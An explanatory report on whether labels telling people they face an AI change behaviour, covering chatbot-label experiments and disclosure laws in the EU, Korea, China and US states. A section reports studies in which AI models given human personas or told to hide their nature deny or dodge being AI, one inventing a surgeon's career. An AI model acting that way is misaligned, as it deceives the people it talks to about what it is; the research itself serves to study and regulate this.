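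That awkwardness is probably a small danger with AI. Customers in the 2019 loan trial were curt with the labelled bot, which doesn't suggest they worried much about offending it. The adviser's sense of licence is harder to rule out, because people decide how a sales bot behaves. A firm might tell its bot to bargain more aggressively because it assumes that customers who have read the label know what to expect. The adviser experiments don't test this, and the advisers in them disclosed a conflict of interest, which an AI label alone does not do.

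An AI label also gives a firm little reason to improve its bot. A restaurant with a B can earn an A by cleaning its kitchen, but an honest and helpful bot carries the same label as a dishonest one. A firm can lawfully drop the label only by replacing the bot with a person. A firm that wants to keep its bot can try to offset the label's effect, as YunYou could with its human-sounding voice.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

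For years, the standard example of a successful disclosure rule was the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed in their windows since 1998. The county had long inspected restaurants, so the main change was that customers could see the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change.

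"The Effect of Information on Product Quality: Evidence from Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards" found that inspection scores rose by about 5% when restaurants in Los Angeles County had to display their hygiene grades. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%, relative to the rest of California and to admissions for other digestive disorders.

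The last result hasn't held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, during a salmonella outbreak across Southern California, and were already falling when grading began. The original method also produced almost the same "effect" in Southern Californian counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. When Ho and colleagues corrected the statistical model, the effect disappeared.

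In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to the rest of California, but accept that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Such a spillover is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began four years before the grades were introduced.

The correction also makes the higher inspection scores weaker evidence of better hygiene, although Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to show that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors had not simply become more generous. The revenue result doesn't depend on the fall in illness and still suggests that customers noticed the grades and acted on them.

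Customers also seem to respond to hygiene scores online. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a collaboration with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. An additional alert, shown only for the worst restaurants, cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get a second one. The city already had the scores, so these effects came from changing where and how people saw them.

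### What an AI label has in common with them

A diner sees a restaurant's one-letter hygiene grade while deciding where to eat, and she can go elsewhere if she dislikes it. The Medicare letter was longer, but it compared plans that its reader could choose. Contract terms are long, and a buyer gets them after she has made up her mind, with no chance to negotiate.

Making a disclosure short isn't enough to make it effective. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman describe a laboratory experiment in which replacing the long legal prospectus for mutual funds with a short summary made no measurable difference to what people bought. An AI label is shorter than any prospectus, but it compares less well with a hygiene grade in other ways.

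Even a short delay or distraction between a disclosure and a decision can severely weaken the disclosure's effect, according to the same review. An AI label usually appears at the start of a conversation, and the customer may not decide until much later. In a text chat, a banner that stays on the screen solves this problem. On the phone, the bot would have to repeat that it is an AI before the customer agrees to anything.

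A hygiene grade gives customers something to act on because it describes the quality of what the restaurant sells. An AI label describes only the seller's method, not whether the price is fair, how the firm has instructed the system or whose interests it serves. The label is a poor clue to these things, though customers may use it as one. In the games with ChatGPT, people who treated the label as a warning were often wrong, because the AI cooperated more than human players did.

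An AI label helps people choose only if they have an alternative. Responders in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues could pick a human opponent, and most did. A customer can't do that if the company offers only a bot, and she can't go elsewhere if all its competitors also use bots. The label may still make her more careful about what she tells the bot. Warnings that frighten people without offering an immediate remedy can backfire, because people then avoid thinking about the risk. An AI label is much less frightening than a cancer warning, so it is more likely to be useless than harmful in this way.

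Many people also fail to notice missing information. Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, usually because they expect bad reviews. Audiences should be suspicious, but these films initially do better than films that critics have seen and panned. If people overlook a missing AI label just as easily, they won't conclude that an unlabelled partner is human, and labelling AI will do little for human workers whom callers mistake for machines. A firm that wants customers to know its staff are human may have to tell them.

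### Do people notice chatbot labels?

People notice a prominent label but often learn nothing from it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

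| | No label | AI label | AI label and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |

Afterwards, 97.8% of the second group remembered the label. So did 29.5% of the people who had never seen one, which shows that recall is an imperfect measure of attention. If the same share of people in the labelled group would have "remembered" a label without noticing it, the share who really noticed was

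(0.978 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) = 0.97

so inattention can't explain why the label had no effect. The better explanation is that in every group, 98% to 99% of people recognised that they were talking to an AI chatbot. The test was also precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

This is compatible with the 80% fall in loan sales after disclosure, because those customers were on the phone with a bot they could mistake for a person. Together, the findings suggest that an AI label matters mainly where people would otherwise be wrong or unsure about whether they are dealing with an AI.

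Revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its influence, whereas disclosing a bank's interest had no effect in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. The chatbot's instructions included an order to hide its aim, and this plain evidence of bad faith may explain the difference, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test the parts of the message separately. A campaign could also leave such an order out of its disclosure, and the researchers argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

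The equivalent in bargaining might be a notice that a sales bot is instructed to get the highest price the customer will pay. Nobody in these experiments bargained, so its effect is a guess, but it would probably make customers bargain harder. Telling people that a person receives a machine's earnings, by contrast, made them more generous. Both notices concern whose interests the AI serves, so "more transparency" could raise or lower offers depending on which fact a firm has to reveal.

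Fuller warnings don't always change what people do. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure. But the warning did not clearly make them less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship.

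Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection, but their data do not rule out a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect on how right people felt runs from a fall of 0.19 standard deviations to a rise of 0.03. It therefore includes falls larger than 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter.

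Labels are easier to miss outside chat windows. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports a test of four ways to label AI-made video advertisements. Even with the most noticeable, a text label that stayed on screen throughout, only 49% of viewers recognised that the advertisement used AI.

### When most agents are AI

Irfan (2026) argues in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* that people stop paying attention to constant warnings, even important ones. His article is an opinion piece about labels on images and video, and the chatbot experiments can't test the claim because each participant had only one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that even their more effective disclosure might weaken as people get used to it.

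A label also tells people less as AI becomes more common, even if they read it every time. In the made-up example at the start, people who saw no labels offered everyone the average. If M is the machine penalty and s is the share of partners that are AI, labelling every AI

- lowers the offer to an AI by (1 − s) · M
- raises the offer to a human by s · M

If the share of AI partners rises from that example's 60% to 95%, the change from learning that a partner is an AI shrinks from 0.40M to 0.05M, and the change from learning that a partner is human grows from 0.60M to 0.95M. People would learn little from an AI label because nearly everyone would already have assumed their partner was an AI. Labeling the humans would be simpler, provided that bots couldn't easily copy the label.

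An AI label will keep more of its effect than the formula implies if, once bots are common, people stay as generous to unknown partners as they were in the ChatGPT games. It will also keep its effect wherever a firm has designed a bot to pass for a person.

Routine labels could help firms that break the rule. A customer who has heard hundreds of bots identify themselves may assume that any unlabeled caller is human. She would then be easier to fool than someone who had never heard a label and was suspicious of every call.

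## The European Union's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI

Companies in the European Union can no longer choose whether most of their conversational AI systems identify themselves. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has made disclosure compulsory. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design any AI system meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. There are exceptions for systems that are obviously AI and for some that help to fight crime. (Article 50 also covers the marking of AI-generated content and the labelling of deepfakes, which are separate duties.)

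The European Commission published its guidelines on the article 13 days before the duty began. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But Article 50(1) is two sentences long, so regulators will probably rely on the guidelines for most of the detail.

### Who must disclose what, and when

Article 50(1) binds only the provider, meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it to use under their own name. It does not bind deployers, who use an AI system professionally. A shop that commissions its own chatbot is therefore responsible for the disclosure, but a shop that rents a ready-made one can leave it to the vendor. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people in the EU use their systems' output.

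This leaves a gap, because a vendor could supply a bot that identifies itself as an AI and a shop could then instruct it not to. A company that modifies a system and puts it to use under its own name can become a provider. But the European Commission's example is a company that adds new training data, a much bigger change than adding a sentence to a bot's instructions.

People must receive the information clearly and no later than their first interaction with the system. That rules out late disclosure, which reduced the bot's sales less than early disclosure did in the 2019 loan trial.

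The notice must make clear that the counterpart is not human. The Commission doesn't consider it enough to include a line in the terms and conditions, call the bot an "assistant" or announce that a website's services use AI. It also considers a statement that the system uses a large language model too technical by itself.

The duty applies only when a person deals with the AI directly. A customer service worker who sends replies drafted by an AI doesn't have to mention it, as long as she properly reviews them first. A company isn't exempt just because its staff could step in. An algorithm that posts a fixed price without interacting with the buyer seems to fall outside the rule, although its take-it-or-leave-it price is much like a proposer's offer in the ultimatum game.

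### The two exceptions

A provider can skip the notice if the AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard that comes from EU consumer law. The European Commission reads this narrowly, to mean that an average member of the likely audience should have almost no doubt they are dealing with an AI. It isn't enough that people know chatbots exist. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but a helpdesk chatbot does not. A provider also can't rely on the exception if the system is open to the public, including children, elderly people or others to whom it would be less obvious that the system is an AI.

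Nearly everyone in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognised the chatbot without a label, but a similar chatbot open to the public would probably still need one in the EU. The Commission's reading therefore leads to many labels that most people don't need, in order to protect the few who would otherwise be fooled. The Commission worries about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring familiar notices, and considers a single prominent notice enough in most cases.

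The other exception covers AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, such as an AI used undercover online. It also applies to public authorities other than the police. But a system that takes reports of crime from the public must disclose that it is an AI, even on a bank's fraud hotline.

### Voice calls and AI agents

The European Commission expects a phone call with an AI to begin with an explicit spoken statement that it is an AI. A distinctive tone isn't enough. The Commission recommends periodic reminders in longer calls where appropriate, and thinks they are likely to be needed in riskier settings such as financial advice, insurance and complaints. A call offering to renew a loan might well count as a riskier setting. A human-sounding voice makes it harder for a provider to argue that the caller is obviously an AI, but a bot that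 says "um", like YunYou's, would probably be lawful as long as it first identified itself as an AI.

The duty covers AI agents that can deal with people while making bookings, buying things or negotiating contracts. Only the guidelines, not Article 50(1) itself, require such an agent to also disclose whom it is acting for. Yet people in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues were much more generous to a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. Disclosing whom the agent acts for is therefore more likely to win it better treatment than disclosing that it is an AI, but the requirement to do so has a weaker legal basis.

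Providers often can't know in advance whom an agent will deal with, so the Commission wants agents instructed to identify themselves whenever they are reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, including an employee who represents a company. The Commission also suggests digital credentials that would let people verify an agent's identity and authority. These could make it harder for an agent to lie about whom it serves, but a lack of credentials wouldn't prove that a partner is human.

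### Why the EU requires disclosure

The transparency required by Article 50 of the AI Act is meant to reduce impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud, and to protect trust in society, according to the European Commission's summary of the Act's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose). For conversational AI, it is also meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on the system, and judge how far to trust it. In its 2021 proposal for the law, the Commission also said that people who know about the AI can step back from the situation.

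The Commission lists non-discrimination and consumer protection among the rights that transparency supports, but it doesn't give fair bargaining as a reason for disclosure or claim that a label leads to better offers or a fairer division of money.

Lower offers to a labelled AI therefore don't show that the rule has failed by its own standard. The evidence is mixed on the more relevant question of whether people judge an AI more accurately once they know what it is. Labels helped trustors judge the bots in Jiang and colleagues' game, but many people who knew they were playing against ChatGPT were too pessimistic about it.

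### A haggling bot and a purchasing agent

Suppose a furniture shop in Lyon lets customers haggle with a bot over a sofa priced at €1,000. Marie wants the sofa and has an AI agent, made by another company, that can haggle for her. The disclosure the law requires depends on who talks to whom.

| Buyer's side | Shop's side | Who must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Marie | Bot | The bot tells Marie that it is an AI and, under the guidelines, that it acts for the shop |
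| Marie's agent | Salesperson | The agent tells the salesperson that it is an AI and, under the guidelines, that it acts for Marie |
| Marie's agent | Bot, in the shop's public chat window | Both identify themselves, since either might be talking to a person |
| Marie's agent | Bot, through a direct link between the two systems | Neither has to identify itself to the other |
| Marie | Salesperson who reviews and sends offers drafted by an AI | Nobody |

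In each case, whoever provides the AI is legally responsible. The provider is the shop if it had the bot built under its own name, and otherwise the bot's vendor. Marie has no duty to tell anyone about her agent, because she is only its user. At key steps, such as when it asks her to authorise the purchase, the agent should remind Marie that it is an AI.

None of this covers the price. Suppose the shop would accept €800 but has told the bot to get as much as it can. The bot can estimate that Marie would pay €950, hold out for that amount, and satisfy Article 50(1) by announcing at the start that it is an AI acting for the shop. Nobody has to tell her about the instruction, the estimate or the €800. Consumer law separately forbids the shop to mislead her about the sofa's main characteristics, but that rule doesn't address how hard the bot bargains.

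Disclosure might also cost Marie money when her agent deals with the salesperson. If discounts shrank by 18%, the gap between players labelled AI and those labelled human in the three-player game, a €100 discount would become €82. A salesperson paid to close deals may not react like a player in a game, and he might find an agent easier to deal with than a person. But the agent's provider can't lawfully offer a setting that hides the AI to protect Marie from this risk.

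She could still tell the agent to pretend to be her. Whether that works depends on how firmly its provider has built in the disclosure.

### Do AI systems admit what they are?

The European Commission understands the duty to mean that providers must design a system to disclose that it is an AI at the start of an interaction, and again whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it.

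Older AI systems were bad at answering when people asked whether they were human. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) collected more than 2,500 phrasings related to "Are you a robot?" and found that Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and a research chatbot often failed to confirm that they weren't human.

More recent models usually answer correctly when asked whether they are AI, unless they have been given a human character to play. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models 20 versions of the question. As plain assistants, most of the models said they were AI almost every time. Simply telling a model that it was a 20-year-old woman called Jane could push the rate below 50% for most of them, even without an instruction to hide that they were AI. When the instructions also forbade them to say they were AI, every model disclosed it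 less than 1.5% of the time. When the researchers kept that ban but added a rule to always disclose when asked, disclosure stayed below 25%.

*RealityTest*, a larger study from the same British government institute, shows how much models differ in how often they disclose that they are AI. The researchers gave 17 text models and six speech models roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. They asked the models directly whether they were AI, using questions worded by people recruited for the study. The text models disclosed it between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 13% of cases, and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%.

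The wording of the question explained 26% of the variation in text models' answers, more than the choice of model did (18%). A regulator who tests a sales bot with one standard question could therefore get a misleading result. Longer conversations made the models more honest in some scenarios and less honest in others, so a test at the start of a chat may not predict how the bot answers later in a negotiation.

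Honest answers also help only the people who ask. In a survey for the same study, 63% of 503 British adults said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. But when the researchers asked 784 people what they would say to find out, they asked directly in only 31% of the responses. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. This is a good argument for a notice at the start, which also informs people who don't suspect an AI or are reluctant to ask.

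A customer might instead ask an apparent expert about the expert's training. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested questions of this kind on 16 models that anyone can download. The models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in an average of 36% when given a professional persona. The rate was 60% for a financial adviser and 24% for a neurosurgeon. One model with the neurosurgeon persona described a six-year residency and thousands of operations. The questions didn't ask outright whether the model was an AI, so many of the answers weren't denials, but a customer who hears about a 25-year career is unlikely to think she is talking to software.

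The wording of instructions also mattered. In a second experiment, Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, which raised disclosure from 23% to 67%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%. A provider can therefore increase disclosure by adding one specific sentence if nobody is trying to prevent it, but the results from Gausen and colleagues suggest that such a sentence does little against a direct order to hide.

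These failures don't show that companies are breaking the law, because Article 50(1) applies to complete AI systems, not directly to the general-purpose models underneath them. A provider can add a fixed banner or recorded greeting that doesn't depend on the model, along with a filter that catches questions about the bot's identity. A company that builds a sales bot on another company's model and writes its persona will often be the provider. In that case, it is responsible for disclosure even if the model stays in its persona.

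Marie's agent is a harder case, because its provider controls the design but she tells it what to do. In the tests, the order to hide that it was an AI was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company normally writes. An agent may be less likely to follow the same order from a user. Both of the institute's studies came out before August 2026, so they can't show whether providers have since made disclosure harder to switch off.

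### Fines and enforcement so far

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €60,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million.

The smaller figure may not deter much. If the authorities catch one case in 20 and always impose the maximum fine, a start-up that cares only about money will still hide its AI whenever doing so earns it more than €3,000. Losing the product would hurt more. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes and cyber threats* (2026).

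Anyone who believes a company has broken the rule can complain. Most cases will go to national market surveillance authorities, which supervise products on the EU market. According to the European Commission, its AI Office is responsible only where one company provides both the system and the underlying model, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore handle a complaint about ChatGPT, while a French authority would normally handle one about a Lyon shop's bot, even if the bot ran on the same model.

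By 27 August 2026, less than four weeks after the duty began, no authority had announced a fine under Article 50 or an investigation of a named start-up. That is too soon to tell whether enforcement will be strict.

The AI Act's later deadlines don't postpone the duty to disclose. The rules for high-risk AI will apply only from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, but conversational systems had no such grace period, even if they had been on the market for years.

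### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI, or on AI that the law classes as high-impact. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government said when the law took effect that it would not impose fines for at least a year. Companies must notify only the product's users under the Korean law, while the EU's duty covers anyone the AI talks to. A salesperson contacted by a customer's AI purchasing agent probably isn't its user, so the Korean rule may not protect him.

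China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require a conspicuous label on services that imitate a person in conversation or writing if the public could be confused. The EU's obviousness exception is similar, but it makes disclosure the default and exempts a provider only if it can show that there is almost no risk of confusion.

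## Bot and chatbot disclosure laws in the United States

No general federal law in the United States requires an AI to identify itself. Several states have disclosure laws, but most cover fewer situations than Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Depending on the state, a company may have to disclose a bot only if the company intends to deceive people, a customer asks, or a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human. The general ban on deceptive business practices applies in every state and can cover an undisclosed AI that the disclosure laws miss.

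### California's bot law

California passed the first of these laws, SB 1001, in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. Its core provision, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

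The second kind of intent makes the law very narrow. Suppose a lender's chatbot poses as a woman called Jane and describes a loan accurately. The lender has hidden that Jane is a bot, but it hasn't obviously deceived the customer about the loan. A court might treat Jane's identity as part of the content, but the law mentions the two separately.

Lawmakers were mainly worried about fake social media accounts, according to ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), an article for trial lawyers. Such accounts had spread Russian propaganda before the 2016 election and inflated the popularity of people and products. The article says SB 1001 covers only social media platforms with at least 10 million users and leaves out bots on shopping websites. The article seems to be mistaken, because the law's core provision applies to bots used "online", which the law defines to include any public-facing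 website or app.

A phone call probably falls outside SB 1001, since the law defines a bot as an automated online account. An older California law requires a live voice to introduce calls from automatic dialling machines, ask whether the recipient consents to hear a recorded message, and disclose if the message uses an artificial voice. Lawmakers wrote that rule for recordings, so it is unclear how far it applies to an AI that can hold a conversation.

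SB 1001 applies to whoever uses the bot, whereas the EU's duty falls on the provider. A shopper could therefore in principle break SB 1001 if she told her purchasing agent to pose as her and used it to deceive a seller in California about the content of its messages.

SB 1001 names no enforcer and sets no penalty. The state attorney general can act under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). Private individuals probably can't sue under SB 1001, but a deceived customer could sue for fraud or under general consumer law. The state expected little enforcement. ABTL cites an official estimate that investigations and prosecutions would cost tens of thousands of dollars, less than the cost of one full-time lawyer.

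It isn't clear whether anyone has ever enforced SB 1001. Prosecutors have little reason to rely on it, because if they can prove both kinds of intent it requires, they can usually also prove fraud or false advertising, for which other laws already provide remedies.

A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed the intent requirement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), the amended bill covered any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could believe was human. The bot's user would have had to make sure the bot identified itself at the start, answered truthfully when asked and never tried to mislead anyone about what it was. The bill also named public enforcers, including the attorney general and district attorneys.

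The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a rule covering harmless bots as well as deceptive ones would violate First Amendment free speech protections. The committee replied that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements and that generative AI output is less closely tied to any person's own speech. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, so no court ruled on the question.

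### Disclosure on request in Utah

Utah passed its disclosure rules in 2024 and narrowed them in 2025. The current statute, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only if the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether she is dealing with a human or an AI. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the original rule also covered dealings between businesses, and the current one excludes sales of securities and insurance.

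A customer who remarks that the salesperson sounds like a robot probably hasn't made a clear request. Most of the responses people gave in *RealityTest* were also indirect, so many customers' attempts to find out whether they are talking to an AI may not trigger the duty to disclose, and customers who suspect nothing won't ask.

The rule is stricter for people in licensed occupations. They must disclose their use of generative AI at the start of any "high-risk" interaction, meaning one that involves sensitive data, such as health or financial records, or personal advice that could shape a major decision. They must disclose it aloud in a spoken conversation and in writing before a written one.

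A business can avoid the uncertainty by having its AI identify itself at the start and throughout the conversation. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection then can't penalise it for failing to disclose. This option should appeal to a company that doubts whether its chatbot will answer truthfully, but it will appeal less to one that expects to lose most of its sales by disclosing.

The division can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation. A court can also make the business give up the money it received through the violation, and can pass that money on to injured customers. Under the statute, a business accused of breaking Utah's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by arguing that the AI made the false statement.

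### Reasonable people in Maine and California

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies when a business uses a chatbot, or any other computer technology, in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing she is dealing with a human. The business must then notify her clearly and conspicuously that she isn't, whatever its intentions and whether or not she asks. The law covers spoken as well as written conversation, so it would apply to a sales call from a bot with a convincing voice.

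Maine lets a company leave out the label if it judges that customers will recognise the bot anyway, whereas the EU makes disclosure the default. The law firm Verrill (2025) expects many companies to disclose in every case because the judgement depends heavily on the facts. A text chatbot that nearly everyone recognises as a bot may not need a label, but a bot with a convincing voice probably needs one.

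Maine's statute also doesn't state when a company must give the notice. Companies have a reason to wait, since the lender in the 2019 sales-call experiment lost fewer sales when it disclosed late. A court could still decide that a customer who listened to a ten-minute pitch from a supposed human had already been misled.

A similar California rule for large companies takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and its final text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). A business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not represent its customer service chatbot as human. It must also disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to mistake it for a human. "Customer service" includes dealing with prospective customers about a sale, so the rule should cover many sales bots. It doesn't cover a chatbot that negotiates with a retailer's suppliers.

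Under the same law, when a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must either make a good-faith effort to connect her with one within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. Most disclosure duties include no such alternative. But the law doesn't require that the employee be able to offer a better price, so a customer who dislikes haggling with the bot may wait 15 minutes for someone who can only repeat the bot's offer.

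Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and customers can't sue under this law. The maximum total depends on how courts count violations, and the text has no rule for this. If a company hid its bot in 1,000 conversations, the maximum would be $5,000 if they counted as a single violation and almost $10 million ($5,000 + 999 × $10,000) if each counted separately.

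Even a $10,000 penalty may not deter a company that makes a lot of money from each sale. If prosecutors catch one violation in 20, that penalty makes hiding the AI unprofitable only when the company gains less than $500 per conversation from doing so. For Utah's $2,500 fine, the limit is $125.

### Companion chatbots

Most of the recent state laws deal with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with such laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

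All twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, and some require repeated notices. New York's law has required regular disclosures since November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI. After every three hours of continuous use, it must also repeat that disclosure and remind the minor to take a break, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

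Reminders that a chatbot is an AI make more sense as protection against emotional dependence than against mistaking it for a human. A teenager who has downloaded a companion app generally knows what it is, but she may still start treating it as a person after several hours. Repeated notices could interrupt that, or she might equally start to ignore them.

Washington's law goes furthest on identity. Tobey and colleagues note that it will require providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states forbid this only with minors. New York has also enacted a law that will ban chatbots from pretending to be human with children, starting on 1 January 2027. The attorney general will be able to sue for damages or ask a court to shut the chatbot down, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.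 California also passed stricter rules in September 2026. From July 2027, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*.

These laws have little to do with bargaining. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes, though MultiState warns that Oregon's and Washington's do not clearly distinguish companions from customer service bots. The two roles can overlap, as when a companion chatbot persuades a lonely user to buy a premium subscription.

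Some companion chatbot laws let users enforce the rules themselves. California lets people sue if they are injured by a violation, and Orrick reports that Oregon and Washington will let individuals sue providers for damages set by statute. Fixed damages are useful because a user who mistook a bot for a person may find it hard to show how much money the harm is worth.

### The general ban on deception

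A company that hides an AI can break the law even where no chatbot statute applies. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce. Under a policy the commission has followed since 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and if it is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

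Failing to disclose an AI isn't always misleading, because a plain text box with no name or picture may give customers no reason to think a person is typing. A human name, a photograph or a voice that says "um" could easily lead them to think they are dealing with a person.

Experiments are most useful for deciding whether the omission was material. They can show whether customers act differently after learning that a salesperson is a bot, which suggests whether its identity mattered to them. The 80% fall in loan sales in the 2019 experiment is about as strong as such evidence gets, and a regulator could use it to argue that most people who bought a loan from the hidden bot would have refused it had they known.

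The lender couldn't easily defend itself by showing that the bot was as competent as a good human worker and that customers avoided it only out of prejudice. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), a case about yellow pine sold as white pine, the Supreme Court held that buyers are entitled to get what they choose, even if they choose it out of whim or ignorance. So a court doesn't have to decide whether customers were wise to avoid the bot.

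Other experiments would help the company, such as the freight trial, where disclosure made drivers only about 11% less likely to respond. An effect of that size might still be material, since the law sets no minimum percentage, but the company would have more room to argue that it isn't. Experiments in which people recognise the chatbot without a label are less relevant, because those people haven't been deceived, whether or not the information would matter to them.

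The machine penalty is more relevant to this legal test than to most questions about disclosure duties, because a deceived customer believes she is dealing with a human. If the penalty in the ultimatum game with ChatGPT applied to two parties dividing $1,000, hiding the AI would cost the person dealing with it $28. Hardly anyone would sue over $28, but a public agency could act on behalf of thousands of people who each lost that much.

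A customer who was unsure whether she was dealing with an AI has a weaker claim, because the company could argue that it had not misled her. The opaque treatment suggests, however, that a label might have changed her offer by nearly as much.

State chatbot laws change what a prosecutor must prove. Under Maine's law, a prosecutor need only show that a reasonable consumer might take the bot for a human, not that the consumer would have acted differently had she known. California's SB 1001 is harder to use against a dishonest sales bot than the state's existing consumer law, because SB 1001 requires proof of intent and the older law does not.

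### Cases so far

The closest federal cases involve fake people and messages, not bots that sell or negotiate. In 2016, the operators of the dating site Ashley Madison settled with the Federal Trade Commission and a group of states over allegations that included using fake profiles of women to persuade men to buy memberships. In 2024, the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, agreed to pay $5 million to settle a case brought by the commission and the Los Angeles district attorney. They had allegedly sent users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from real people, then charged for hints about the senders.

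These cases show that regulators will treat a fake person as a deception when it helps make a sale. But the customers were paying for contact with a real person, or for information about one, so the product itself was fake. A customer who buys a sofa from an undisclosed bot still receives the product they paid for. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on whether hiding an AI salesperson is material.

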